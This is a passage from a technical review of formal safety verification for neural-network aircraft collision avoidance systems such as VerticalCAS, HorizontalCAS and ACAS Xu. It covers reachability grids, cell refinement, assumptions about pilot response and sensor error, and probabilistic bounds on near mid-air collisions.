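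Such periods occur only when the rings don't interact. Jarrah and colleagues give an example in which a ring of two cells feeds into a ring of three, and period 6 disappears. If P leads to A as well as to Q, A receives a new arrival every second step. Those arrivals circulate and soon fill all three positions of the ring, so only the alternation of P and Q remains. A single cell that leads to itself has a similar effect on every cell it can reach. Jarrah and colleagues also show that almost all large random networks settle to a fixed set. But in their random networks any cell can connect to any other, whereas an aircraft can only move to nearby cells.

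The edge cells give a better reason to expect convergence in collision avoidance, although the 2019 paper doesn't mention it. An intruder may arrive at the edge at any second. If it can reach a cell $k$ seconds after arriving, that cell is in every reachable set from $k$ seconds after τ = 0 onwards, because an intruder could always have arrived exactly $k$ seconds earlier. A cell can drop in and out of the sets only if no new arrival can reach it. Any encounters in such cells must be left over from the countdown, like the VerticalCAS encounters that were 390 ft apart at τ = 0. In the published runs, those cells emptied instead of cycling.

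### Accumulating the reachable cells

Waiting for a cycle to close is unnecessary. A simple remedy, which Julian and Kochenderfer don't propose but which follows from their step rule, is to keep every cell that has been reachable since τ became 0. Let $T$ be the step at which τ first reaches 0, and let

$$U_k = \mathcal{R}_T \cup \mathcal{R}_{T+1} \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{R}_{T+k}$$

The step rule treats each cell separately, so applying it to a union gives the union of the separate results. Therefore $F(U_k) = \mathcal{R}_{T+1} \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{R}_{T+k+1}$, and

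$$U_{k+1} = U_k \cup F(U_k)$$

The accumulated set never loses cells, and once a step adds none, no later step can add any. Since there are only $n$ cells, the set must stop growing within $n$ steps. At that point $F(U_k) \subseteq U_k$, so the accumulated set is invariant and the inductive argument for all future time applies.

Accumulating the sets loses no precision, because the union contains an NMAC cell exactly when at least one of the individual sets does. In the example with period 6, the accumulated set is {P, A}, then {P, Q, A, B}, then all five cells. One more step confirms that it has stopped growing, and the computation ends before the first cycle is complete. For VerticalCAS, accumulation reduces the worst case from $10^{605}$ steps to 147,060.

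A program doesn't have to recompute the whole union at each step either. It can follow only the cells that are new:

```
seen ← the reachable set when τ first reaches 0
new ← seen
while new is not empty
    if new contains an NMAC cell
        return "not proved"
    next ← all successor cells of the cells in new
    new ← next, without the cells already in seen
    add new to seen
return "safe for all time"
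```

The loop processes each cell at most once, so the entire search after τ = 0 takes no more work than one step over the full grid. The edge cells are in the starting set and never leave it.

The accumulated set does not record when each state is reached. For VerticalCAS, it would include the encounters at 390 ft, so it could not show that the guaranteed separation later rises to 530 ft. It would, however, give the smallest guaranteed separation over the whole period after τ = 0, whereas the paper reports only the values at the beginning and end of that period.

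The program must accumulate a separate set for each value of τ. The VerticalCAS set covers the entire grid at τ = 40, so if the program dropped τ and pooled positions from the whole countdown, every proof would fail immediately. There would also be no single $F$ to test the pooled set against, because the step rule changes during the countdown.

The limit of $n$ steps depends on a finite grid. If the grid had no upper or lower boundary, an ownship climbing away from the intruder at 25 ft/s would enter new cells every second, and the accumulated set would grow forever even though the aircraft were getting safer. With boundaries, the encounter leaves the grid, and the edge cells account for any return. Methods that carry exact polygons from step to step have a related problem, because there are infinitely many polygons and the sequence may never repeat. They can still succeed if a later set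 fits inside an earlier one.

### Stopping early

If the analyst stops the computation after some number of safe steps, the first half of the inductive argument still holds, and no encounter has an NMAC at any test up to that point. In Julian and Kochenderfer's study of the toy car, the algorithm always runs for a fixed number of steps, given as an input, and returns one reachable set for each. That was enough for the car because the set eventually contained only the goal.

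For VerticalCAS, a finite guarantee covers encounters that end before the run does. An intruder flying straight relative to the ownship crosses at most 1,000 ft of the NMAC cylinder, so a run that continues for $k$ seconds after τ = 0 covers every such encounter with a relative horizontal speed of at least $1{,}000/k$ ft/s. That is about 34 ft/s (20 knots) for $k = 29$ and about 10 knots for $k = 60$. The guarantee does not cover slow overtakes or aircraft flying side by side. Accumulation bounds the search after τ = 0, so there is little reason to stop early on a grid of this size, and finite guarantees matter more for methods without a grid.

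### A path that no aircraft can fly

When an NMAC cell enters the set, the remedy above is no help. The path to that cell may be real or spurious.

The five-cell toy problem becomes unprovable if a coarser grid merges cells 1 and 2. Originally, cell 1 could lead to the NMAC in cell 0, but no encounter from the edge ever entered cell 1. Call the merged cell M. It inherits the successors of both its parts:

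| Cell | Possible cells one second later |
|---|---|
| 4 (sensing edge) | 4, 3 |
| 3 | 3, M |
| M (cells 1 and 2) | M, 3, 0 |
| 0 (NMAC) | irrelevant |

Starting from the edge, the sets are {4}, {4, 3}, {4, 3, M} and {4, 3, M, 0}, and the proof fails at the third second. Each step of the path 4, 3, M, 0 is possible for some aircraft, but no aircraft can make all of them. The step from 3 ends in the part of M that used to be cell 2, but the step to 0 starts from the part that used to be cell 1. The analysis joins parts of different encounters because it records only that M is occupied, not which part of it.

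M has also become its own successor, since cell 1 could lead to cell 2. An intruder now appears able to stay in M indefinitely, although in the original problem it had to return to cell 3 after one second. Because M remains in every later set, the analysis never rules out the false route to the NMAC.

### How the error accumulates

A cell is its own successor whenever it is larger than the distance the aircraft move in one second. Suppose the ownship descends at 4 ft/s away from a level intruder, and the encounter starts in a cell that runs from 120 to 130 ft. After one second the relative altitude is between 124 and 134 ft. This range overlaps two cells, 120 to 130 ft and 130 to 140 ft, so the original cell is still in the set. It is still there after a minute, when the real separation is at least 360 ft but the analysis can guarantee only 120 ft.

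More generally, if the gap grows by $d$ feet per second and the cells are $w$ feet high, the near edge of the reachable set moves by

$$w \left\lfloor \frac{d}{w} \right\rfloor$$

feet per second, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With cells 10 ft high and $d = 4$, that is 0. With cells 3 ft high, it is 3 ft/s, and the guaranteed separation after a minute is 300 ft. The loss is always less than one cell per second, but it recurs every second, and a long encounter can use up any margin. (The calculation assumes an exactly known rate of descent. A range of rates makes the real loss larger.)

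HorizontalCAS seems to have had this problem. When Julian and Kochenderfer gave both aircraft the same speed, they could not prove safety, because errors of this kind let the intruder in the analysis creep closer than it really could and eventually cause an NMAC.

Some cells lead to themselves because of how the aircraft actually move. If both aircraft fly level, their relative altitude stays constant, so a cell containing that state leads to itself however finely it is split. In HorizontalCAS, an intruder flying parallel to the ownship falls back by only 15 ft each second, so any cell longer than 15 ft also leads to itself. Like cell 3 in the toy problem, such cells are harmless away from the NMAC region.

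### Splitting cells

The usual response to a spurious path is to refine the grid. Julian and Kochenderfer split the toy car's cells until none was its own successor, and they split mostly in three areas. The first was at low speed, where the car's position hardly changes between steps. The second was near the bottom of the valley, where gravity has little effect. The third was the upper part of the right-hand slope, where the engine is barely strong enough to keep the car climbing, so with coarse cells the car would appear stuck.

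This procedure stops only if the real system has no resting point. The car apparently has none, because its network seldom or never leaves the engine off. The test detects only loops of a single cell. Two cells that lead to each other would pass it, and the car could still appear to alternate between them forever, so the proof depended on the final reachability run rather than the splitting rule.

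Collision avoidance allows a more selective approach, because the path leading to an NMAC cell can be traced. In the merged example, tracing 4, 3, M, 0 backwards shows that the encounters entering M and the encounters leaving it for the NMAC occupy different parts of the cell. Splitting M between those parts restores the proof without changing any other cell. Each VerticalCAS box needs 81 verifier queries, so the two new halves need 162, which would take about 0.06 seconds at the average speed of the published run. Irfan and colleagues instead refined their whole ACAS sXu grid.

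In 2019 Julian and Kochenderfer left automatic refinement for collision avoidance to future work. They wanted a program that would find the safety-critical regions on its own and add no more cells than necessary.

Refinement may also go on without an answer. If the path to the NMAC is real, every finer grid will contain some version of it, and every proof will fail. Proofs also fail when the path is spurious but the grid needs another round of splitting, and the analyst cannot tell the two cases apart from the failures alone. The reachability method therefore cannot prove that the real system is unsafe. That requires an actual encounter that ends in an NMAC, found by simulation or by an exact backward search from the collision.

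### Branch and bound over several seconds

Newer methods try to avoid joining unrelated pieces of encounters. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this with CLIPPER, a program that verifies *neural feedback systems*, the paper's term for moving systems controlled by a neural network. CLIPPER combines all the time steps into one calculation, with a copy of the network and the equations of motion for each step. It then bounds the final state with linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances.

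Those expressions preserve the connection between an encounter's starting position and its later positions, which a grid loses by rounding to whole cells after every second. In the merged example, a bound over two seconds could in principle connect the position at the NMAC with the starting position in cell 3, and so show that no single encounter makes both steps.

When the linear bounds are too loose to prove the property, CLIPPER splits the problem in two and tries to prove the property for each half, a strategy called *branch and bound*. It can fix a hidden unit of the network as active in one half and inactive in the other, or cut the range of a state variable in two at any time step. Cutting at an intermediate step also tightens the bounds on the equations of motion from that step on. To choose a split, CLIPPER estimates how much each candidate would improve the final bound. It proves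 the property if it can prove it for every piece, and it sometimes finds a concrete counterexample in the process.

Akinwande and colleagues compared splitting at intermediate steps with splitting only the starting region, allowing 96 pieces in both cases. Intermediate splits gave a useful but modest gain on two benchmarks, making the final reachable set 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller while the computation took 25% and 15% longer.

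They also tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from ARCH-COMP 2025, a competition for tools that verify such systems:

| Tool | Problems solved, of 12 | Time on the unicycle problem |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 79 s |
| CORA | 8 | 13 s |
| immrax | 7 | not solved |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3,941 s |

The required property holds in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six of them. Akinwande and colleagues sampled individual runs and identified four other problems where the property appears to be false. For those four, "solved" means only that CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER failed on a quadrotor problem with 12 state variables and on a spacecraft docking problem with four, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

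CORA was faster on the unicycle and on two navigation problems, probably because their reachable sets rotate. CLIPPER reports each set as a box aligned with the axes, so the wrapping effect forces it to do more splitting. HorizontalCAS would pose the same problem.

None of the 12 problems is a collision avoidance system that switches between networks according to its previous advisory. The longest covers 50 steps, compared with 69 for the VerticalCAS run and 195 for HorizontalCAS. CLIPPER's proofs also cover only a fixed time horizon, and extending one to all future time would still require an invariant set. The two approaches might work better together, with a grid supplying the invariant set and a tool like CLIPPER checking the few suspicious paths over several seconds at once, but Akinwande and colleagues have not tried this.

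## Assumptions about pilots, intruders and sensors

The published proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS assume that pilots respond at once and within narrow limits, that the intruder flies straight and level, and that the ownship knows exactly where the intruder is. Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed these assumptions, mostly one at a time, to see where each proof fails. They were able to fix some of the failures by changing the system.

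### How hard the pilot accelerates

In VerticalCAS, δ widens every acceleration range at both ends. At δ = 5 ft/s², a pilot who receives an ordinary climb advisory may accelerate at 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², where the nominal analysis allows only 12.2. Under COC, the pilot may accelerate at up to 8 ft/s² in either direction instead of 3.

| δ (ft/s²) | Guaranteed separation at τ = 0 | Guaranteed separation once settled | Proof |
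|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | Yes |
| 1 | 375 ft | 530 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | Yes |
| 3 | 200 ft | 510 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | – | No |

At δ = 6, the reachable set comes within 12 ft of the intruder's altitude and the proof fails, although the path to that NMAC may be spurious.

Julian and Kochenderfer attribute the shrinking separation to sluggish responses. An aircraft that changes its vertical rate by $\Delta v$ at a steady acceleration $a$ ends up $\Delta v^2/2a$ short of where an instant change would have put it. For an ownship that goes from level flight to a 1,500 ft/min climb, the shortfall is 26 ft at 12.2 ft/s² and 43 ft at 7.2 ft/s², so the lower acceleration hardly matters. If the ownship enters the same climb from a 2,500 ft/min descent, the shortfalls are 182 and 309 ft. The difference of 127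 ft is less than half of the 289 ft by which the guaranteed separation shrinks between δ = 0 and δ = 5. The rest presumably comes from the pilot's greater freedom under COC and from larger successor regions, which touch more cells. Because δ widens all the ranges together, the results don't separate these effects.

The tolerance is also specific to one set of networks and cells. In Julian and Kochenderfer's first study of VerticalCAS, the proof failed when they let the pilot accelerate at up to 16.1 ft/s², half the acceleration of gravity. That is less than the 17.2 ft/s² that a climb advisory allows at δ = 5 in the second study, which used larger networks and a different grid.

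Real crews often respond in ways that no row of the table covers. EUROCONTROL's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022) used radar recordings from core European airspace to check how crews fly TCAS resolution advisories, and concluded that they often fly them incorrectly. According to Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?*, the study covered nine million flight hours. Crews followed 38% of the advisories, and in 58% of cases they either did not follow them or flew the opposite way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%. For climb and descend advisories, the trade publication FlightGlobal reports that about half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical rate and that opposite reactions accounted for 22%.

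At δ = 5, a pilot who receives a climb advisory must still accelerate upwards at 7.2 ft/s² or more until the ownship reaches the target rate. To cover a pilot who does nothing, δ would have to be 12.2. A larger δ could include opposite responses, but would make a proof impossible, because a pilot who may always fly the wrong way can steer into the intruder whatever the network advises. The VerticalCAS proof therefore covers only crews who comply. An autopilot that flies the advisory would meet this condition much more easily.

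### Turn rates in HorizontalCAS

The HorizontalCAS guarantee of 1,046 ft holds only when δ = 0, which means that the intruder never turns and the ownship flies exactly straight under COC. A slight increase in δ makes an NMAC reachable.

Even a slow turn can take an intruder far from its original path over a long countdown. An intruder flying at 185 ft/s and turning at 0.2 degrees per second ends up about 1,160 ft to one side of that path after a minute, which is more than the guaranteed separation. The network can respond to the turn as it happens, but the analysis has to allow for every such path at once, and for the ownship's imprecise turns.

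Julian and Kochenderfer saw two possible remedies, using smaller cells or making the system more cautious, and chose the second. They reduced the penalty for alerting in the decision process, recomputed the score table and trained new networks on it. The new networks advise a turn in a larger region around the ownship, and the analysis proves them safe at δ = 0.2 degrees per second.

The drawback is that they alert more often, though Julian and Kochenderfer don't say by how much. The extra alerts may also have been unnecessary. The original networks may have failed only because the grid cells were too large, in which case smaller cells would have given the same proof without more alerts.

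An allowance of 0.2 degrees per second is still small, a fifth of the value used for intruders in the decision process. A standard-rate turn, the usual turn in instrument flying, is 3 degrees per second. The proof therefore covers an intruder whose straight flight is imperfect, but not one that makes an ordinary turn.

### A pilot who responds late

All the runs above assume that the pilot acts on each advisory immediately. To allow for a delay of ε seconds, Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot follow any of the ε most recent advisories. The analysis must therefore record the sequence of advisories that led to each box of altitude and vertical rate. For ε = 3 there are 9³ = 729 possible sequences instead of nine possible previous advisories, which raises the maximum number of cells per step from 147,060 to about 11.9 million. For each cell, the program computes a successor region for every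 advisory in the sequence and pools the results. The verifier queries don't change, because the pilot's delay doesn't affect what the network advises in a given state.

This model covers a pilot who always responds a few seconds late, as well as one who follows a new advisory in one second and an old one in the next. It is therefore a harder test than assuming a fixed delay.

With ε = 3 and δ = 0, the network can reverse its advice repeatedly until an NMAC occurs. After a switch from climb to descend, the pilot does not have to descend until the network has advised a descent three times in a row, which removes the last climb from the sequence. If the network keeps reversing sooner than that, the sequence always contains an advisory in the wrong direction, and the aircraft can stay at nearly the same altitude until τ runs out.

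Julian and Kochenderfer prevent repeated reversals with an *online cost*, a penalty the system adds to the network's scores during flight. The analysis tracks the number of reversals along with the recent advisories. When the network would reverse a second time, the system continues the previous advisory instead. The direction can then change only once, and within about three seconds of that change all the recent advisories point the same way, so even the slowest pilot has to comply. With this rule, the reachable set at τ = 0 contains no NMAC.

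The repaired proof applies to the network and the rule together. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the intruder stays level. If the intruder levels off or starts to descend halfway through the encounter, the ownship may need a second reversal, which the rule forbids. The proof can't reveal this weakness because its intruder never manoeuvres. Julian and Kochenderfer also don't report a run that combines the delay with a wider acceleration range. "Safe at δ = 5" and "safe with a three-second delay" are therefore separate results, and neither covers a pilot who both responds late and accelerates gently.

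Another approach is to account for slow pilots when computing the advisories. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note that logic optimised for a pilot who responds the same way to every alert can become less safe when real pilots deviate, and they extend the dynamic programming method to pilots whose responses vary. In *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*, Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues build the delay into a controller that plans turns ahead, and compare it with the standardised ACAS Xu. A table that already allows for delay might need no rule about reversals, but networks trained on it would still need their own proof.

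### What the intruder may do

The VerticalCAS analysis widens the limits only for the ownship. The intruder flies level in every run, including those with δ above 0. This restriction is more fundamental than the others because the networks have no input for the intruder's vertical rate, so they can't distinguish a level intruder from one climbing towards the ownship.

With the nominal limits, the guaranteed separation of 390 ft leaves 290 ft before an NMAC. An intruder climbing at 1,500 ft/min would cover that distance in about 12 seconds. The network receives the shrinking relative altitude as an input and might respond in time, but the proof doesn't show that it would. Removing the restriction would require networks with a fourth input and a grid with a fourth dimension.

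HorizontalCAS fixes the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s. The proof fails at equal speeds because rounding errors in the analysis let the intruder move closer until it eventually closes the gap. When the ownship is 15 ft/s faster, it can fly away from an intruder behind it, and the 15 ft it gains each second offsets some of this error.

Finer cells could reduce that problem, but worst-case analysis would still include every path the intruder can fly, including deliberate pursuit. Julian and Kochenderfer conclude that the method can't guarantee safety when the intruder has at least as much control authority as the ownship, because such an intruder can chase the ownship into an NMAC. A pursuer that is 10 ft/s faster and starts 10,000 ft behind needs almost 16 minutes to come within 500 ft, so the method might still guarantee safety for the first few minutes, though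 not indefinitely.

This matters in practice because many intruders are faster than a small unmanned aircraft. The prototype ACAS Xu networks take both speeds as inputs for that reason. Real pilots don't chase other aircraft, but to exclude pursuit from the analysis, the analyst has to limit how the intruder turns, such as by setting a maximum total change of heading, and then justify that limit.

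The starting positions are also an assumption. The largest starting region that Julian and Kochenderfer proved safe for HorizontalCAS excludes a circle that extends 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship, about 4,800 ft directly to either side and 2,000 ft behind. The system therefore has to react early to an intruder ahead, but can wait until a slower one behind is quite close.

### Errors in the intruder's position

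The network receives a sensor estimate of the intruder's position, which may differ from the true position. If the true state lies in a cell and the estimate is wrong by at most a known amount, the estimate lies in the cell enlarged by that amount. The analysis can allow for the error by computing the set of possible advisories over the enlarged cell and the aircraft's motion from the original cell.

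Julian and Kochenderfer tested HorizontalCAS with a position error of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder. When the intruder is 10,000 ft away, this extends the cell by 500 ft on every side. Query time increased a hundredfold. If the original run's 227 hours increased by the same factor, the analysis would take roughly two and a half years of processor time.

The analysis did not prove the network safe. Many of the enlarged cells contained both a strong left and a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory had been, so the analysis found paths on which the network reverses repeatedly until an NMAC occurs. For example, the sensors might place an intruder that is straight ahead 500 ft to the left in one second and 500 ft to the right in the next, and the network would reverse the turn each time.

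Errors that alternate like this may be rare. A sensor with a constant bias, for example, would place the intruder on the same side every second. But the analysis limits the size of each error, not how quickly it can change, so it has to include the alternating case. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest the same kind of fix as for the slow pilot, either a heavier penalty for reversals or a rule against repeating them, but they did not test it on this problem.

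Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, handle sensor error with a method that works backwards from failure. They describe failure with a function $\ell$ that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at failures, such as a distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state $x$ at time $t$ is the smallest $\ell$ that occurs before a final time $T$ when every sensor error $e$ and disturbance $d$ is as harmful as possible:

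$$V(x,t) = \min_{e(\cdot),\,d(\cdot)} \;\min_{s \in [t,T]} \ell(x(s))$$

If $V$ is positive, the system is safe from that state until $T$. The states where $V$ is zero or negative form the *backward reachable tube*, from which some combination of errors leads to a failure. Solving a differential equation backwards from $T$ gives $V$ on a grid of points. At each point, the solver finds the error and disturbance that reduce $V$ fastest:

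$$H = \min_{e,\,d} \nabla V \cdot f(x, \pi(x+e), d)$$

Here $f$ describes the motion and $\pi$ is the controller, which receives the faulty estimate $x+e$ instead of $x$. If $\pi$ is a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound its outputs over all possible estimates and allow any output within those bounds. This step resembles enlarging the cells in HorizontalCAS. The gain comes afterwards, because the method doesn't round the set of states outwards to boxes at every step.

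Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV, a verification tool that did use such boxes, on a small rover steered by a neural network. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a half-second horizon and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. In a related problem with the rover's original, non-neural controller, they also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid point. The simulations missed many of the states that the method correctly identified as unsafe.

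In the aviation example, an aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The error bounds were set wide enough to contain a chosen share of the network's errors on simulated images. With bounds covering up to 99.68% of those errors, the aircraft was guaranteed to stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. The guarantee does not cover the remaining errors, roughly one in 300. At 99.7% coverage the original controller failed the check, but controllers with different settings passed, so here too the proof succeeded after the controller was changed.

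It is unclear whether the method would help with HorizontalCAS. Three position and heading variables are manageable on a grid, but the HorizontalCAS run covered 195 seconds instead of 20, and the analysis would need a separate value function for each previous advisory. The solver also only approximates $V$ between grid points, so a strict proof would have to bound that numerical error. A tighter method might remove the reversals in the 5% run if they are spurious, but would only confirm them if the network really does alternate between left and right under the errors in that run.

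### Likely and unlikely failures

In most of these experiments, the proof fails because of a long, unlikely sequence in which the pilot picks the wrong old advisory every time or the sensor error changes sign at each step. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) object in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that a single such path, however improbable, makes the whole system count as unsafe.

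A similar objection applies to checks on a single evaluation of a network. One of the standard ACAS Xu properties requires that COC not be the worst-ranked advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) notes that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property, and that an ordinary verifier does not measure how widespread each violation is. Its counting method proved that one of these networks violates the property on at least 2.35% of the relevant inputs. Newer tools bound such proportions quickly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports an average of 21 seconds per problem, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) obtains narrower bounds than another tool on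 most of its ACAS Xu problems. But these proportions are not collision probabilities, because a violation that covers 2% of the inputs may never occur in flight, or may occur just when the aircraft needs a correct advisory to avoid a collision.

Julian's thesis *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks* presents a different method, which searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. If even that sequence is highly unrealistic, the system is probably safe in practice. The method works for networks that take images as inputs, for which reachability analysis is intractable, but it does not guarantee safety.

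### Bounding the probability of an NMAC

Katz and colleagues keep the guarantee and attach probabilities to it. They begin with the same cells and advisory sets as before. Instead of marking a cell as reachable or not, they compute an upper bound $P(c)$ on the probability that an encounter in cell $c$ ends in an NMAC. NMAC cells have $P = 1$. For every other cell,

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C'_{i}} P(c')$$

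The sum runs over a finite list of possible accelerations, each with a probability $p_i$, and $C'_{i}$ contains the cells that the encounter could reach under advisory $a$ with the $i$-th acceleration. Where the grid causes uncertainty, the two maximums select the worst case, which is the most dangerous advisory the network could give in the cell and the most dangerous cell each acceleration could lead to.

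In a made-up cell, three accelerations have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the network advises a climb, the worst successor cells for these accelerations have bounds of 0.01, 0 and 0.20, which gives 0.005 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.045. If it advises a descent, they have bounds of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.10, which gives 0.051. Both advisories are possible in the cell, so its bound is the larger value, 0.051. Ordinary reachability analysis would record only that an NMAC is possible.

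The model of flight is much rougher than the one in the worst-case proofs. Each second, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards at one eighth of gravity, accelerate downwards at the same rate, or not accelerate. After an ordinary climb advisory, the ownship accelerates upwards at a third of gravity with probability 0.5, upwards at half of gravity with probability 0.3, and downwards, against the advisory, with probability 0.2. It also responds to the previous advisory instead of the current one, which adds a one-second delay. The VerticalCAS networks are new and take the intruder's vertical rate as a fourth input, so the intruder no longer has to fly level.

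Choosing the cells was most of the difficulty. Katz and colleagues start with one huge cell and split it wherever the network could give more than one advisory, which puts small cells along the boundaries between advisories. They then split further during the probability calculation, wherever an acceleration could lead to cells with very different bounds. The effect is clearest in a test with the intruder's descent fixed at 90 ft/s:

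| Where the program splits cells | Cells | Bound at τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Only where advisories mix | 0.34 million | 1.0 |
| Also where successor bounds differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| Also where they differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| Also where bounds for different advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 0.0268 |

The grid in the first row gives a bound of 1, which is useless because it is true of any system. A uniform grid would have needed 236 million of the smallest cells. The program finds the critical regions by itself, which is close to the automatic refinement that Julian and Kochenderfer had left to future work.

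The calculation for the full model took about 10 days on nine processor cores. The probability of an NMAC is below 0.0605 for all encounters that begin at τ = 40. The maximum occurs in a cell where the ownship is descending at almost 6,000 ft/min and the intruder, about 660 ft below, is descending at about 4,700 ft/min. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

A bound of 0.0605 is about one in 17, which sounds alarming for a safety system. It doesn't mean that one encounter in 17 ends in an NMAC. It applies to the least favourable starting cell, and the grid inflates it. When Katz and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of various starting points, they found lower probabilities in a similar pattern. The original table had slightly lower probabilities than the networks, so part of the risk comes from the table and the erratic pilot rather than from the networks.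 (The analysis also exposed an error in how they had generated the network policy, which they might otherwise have missed.)

### What the probabilities have to get right

The worst-case proof assumes only limits on what the aircraft can do. It holds regardless of how often each acceleration occurs, as long as the pilot stays within those limits. The probabilistic bound requires a complete list of possible accelerations and the correct probability of each. A pilot who accelerates at a quarter of gravity after a climb advisory is, strictly speaking, outside the model. The bound also stops at τ = 0, so it does not cover aircraft that continue to fly side by side.

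The model's least realistic assumption is that the pilot's acceleration in each second is independent of the acceleration in earlier seconds. An opposite response therefore usually lasts a second or two before a correct one offsets it, and on average the ownship still accelerates in the advised direction at a quarter of gravity. The probability that it accelerates the wrong way for ten seconds in a row is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million.

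Real crews probably don't behave like this. A pilot who misreads a climb advisory as a descent is likely to keep descending until something corrects the mistake. If 34% of advisories lead to a manoeuvre in the opposite direction, as IFATCA reports from the radar study, and even a small share of those last ten seconds, the model underestimates how often sustained errors occur by several orders of magnitude. Because the model draws each response independently, its 20% chance of an opposite response is much less cautious than it looks beside the radar figures. Simulations that treat all encounters alike can also underestimate the risk in those where pilots are less likely to respond, as Londner and Moss (2017) warn in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*.

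A better model could set whether the crew will comply once, at the start of each encounter, and include that in the state, as is done with the previous advisory. The calculation would otherwise stay the same. The bound would almost certainly rise, since no advisory helps a crew that flies against it. Engineers could then see how much of the remaining risk a better network could remove.

Worst-case analysis seems the right standard for the network, which is a fixed program whose every output a verifier can check. It is a poor standard for people, because any limits on their behavior narrow enough to allow a safety proof exclude much of what crews actually do. The probabilistic method sensibly keeps the worst case for the network and the grid and uses probabilities only for the pilots and the intruder. Its main weakness is that it depends on data about how crews respond, which are harder to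 obtain than a faster verifier.

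## The ACAS Xu prototype: chosen encounters and backward search

The HorizontalCAS proof covers a single pair of speeds. The networks trained on an early ACAS Xu table are larger, cover a longer range, and take both aircraft's speeds as inputs. The ACAS sXu prototype for small drones lies between the two.

| | HorizontalCAS | ACAS sXu prototype | ACAS Xu prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 50 | 45 |
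| Hidden layers | 5 of 25 units | 5 of 30 units | 6 of 50 units |
| Position inputs | Cartesian | Cartesian | Distance and bearing |
| Range | 50,000 ft | 36,656 ft | 60,760 ft |
| Ownship speed | 200 ft/s | 100 to 472 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 185 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

A fixed grid works poorly when speeds vary. Dividing the two ACAS Xu speed ranges into steps of 100 ft/s gives 132 combinations. Repeating the HorizontalCAS analysis for each would take about three and a half years of processor time, even if the larger networks took no longer to check. The steps would also be far too coarse, because a 100 ft/s range of possible speeds adds as much as 100 ft of uncertainty to an aircraft's position every second.

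### Small drones at one pair of speeds

Irfan and colleagues kept the grid for ACAS sXu and fixed both speeds. After proving the networks safe at exact turn rates, despite the wrong advisories they had found, they widened every turn rate by δ, for the networks and for the original table:

| δ (degrees per second) | Networks, full starting set | Table, full starting set | Networks, same altitude | Table, same altitude |
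|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 ft | 781 ft | 2,600 ft | 2,756 ft |
| 0.1 | 819 ft | 410 ft | 2,545 ft | 1,789 ft |
| 0.2 | 475 ft | 280 ft | 2,438 ft | 1,778 ft |
| 0.3 | – | – | 993 ft | 541 ft |
| 0.4 | – | – | 922 ft | 485 ft |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820 ft | 460 ft |

The figures are guaranteed horizontal separations, and the proof requires at least 500 ft. With the full starting set, in which the intruder may start directly above or below the ownship, the table fails at δ = 0.1 and the networks fail at δ = 0.2. When both aircraft start at the same altitude, the networks still pass at δ = 0.5. The networks pass in every run where the table passes.

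In all these runs, the ownship is the faster aircraft. The proof therefore does not cover encounters with a much faster intruder, which is where the larger ACAS Xu prototype fails.

### Following chosen encounters forward

Clavière and colleagues analysed the original ACAS Xu networks with a program that starts from the possible initial states of an encounter and computes only the states that can follow, rather than dividing the whole state space into cells. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the ownship at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. The intruder starts anywhere on a circle of radius 8,000 ft around the ownship, with any heading that takes it into the circle, and flies straight. The program follows each encounter for up to 20 seconds. Each advisory takes effect one second after the observation it is based on, to allow for computing time.

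These conditions are too harsh for any controller. An intruder straight ahead closes at 1,300 ft/s. Even if the ownship starts its strongest turn as soon as the delay allows and holds it, the aircraft pass only about 485 ft apart. Some failures would therefore not be evidence of a flaw in the networks.

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, report a further difficulty. When the intruder approaches from the side, Clavière's method can verify only 75% of the area they consider, and takes 10 to 100 times as long there as elsewhere. They used *star sets* instead, which enclose the possible states more tightly than boxes. A star set has a centre $c$, some direction vectors $v_i$, and linear limits on how far a state may lie along each direction:

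$$\Theta = \{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\}$$

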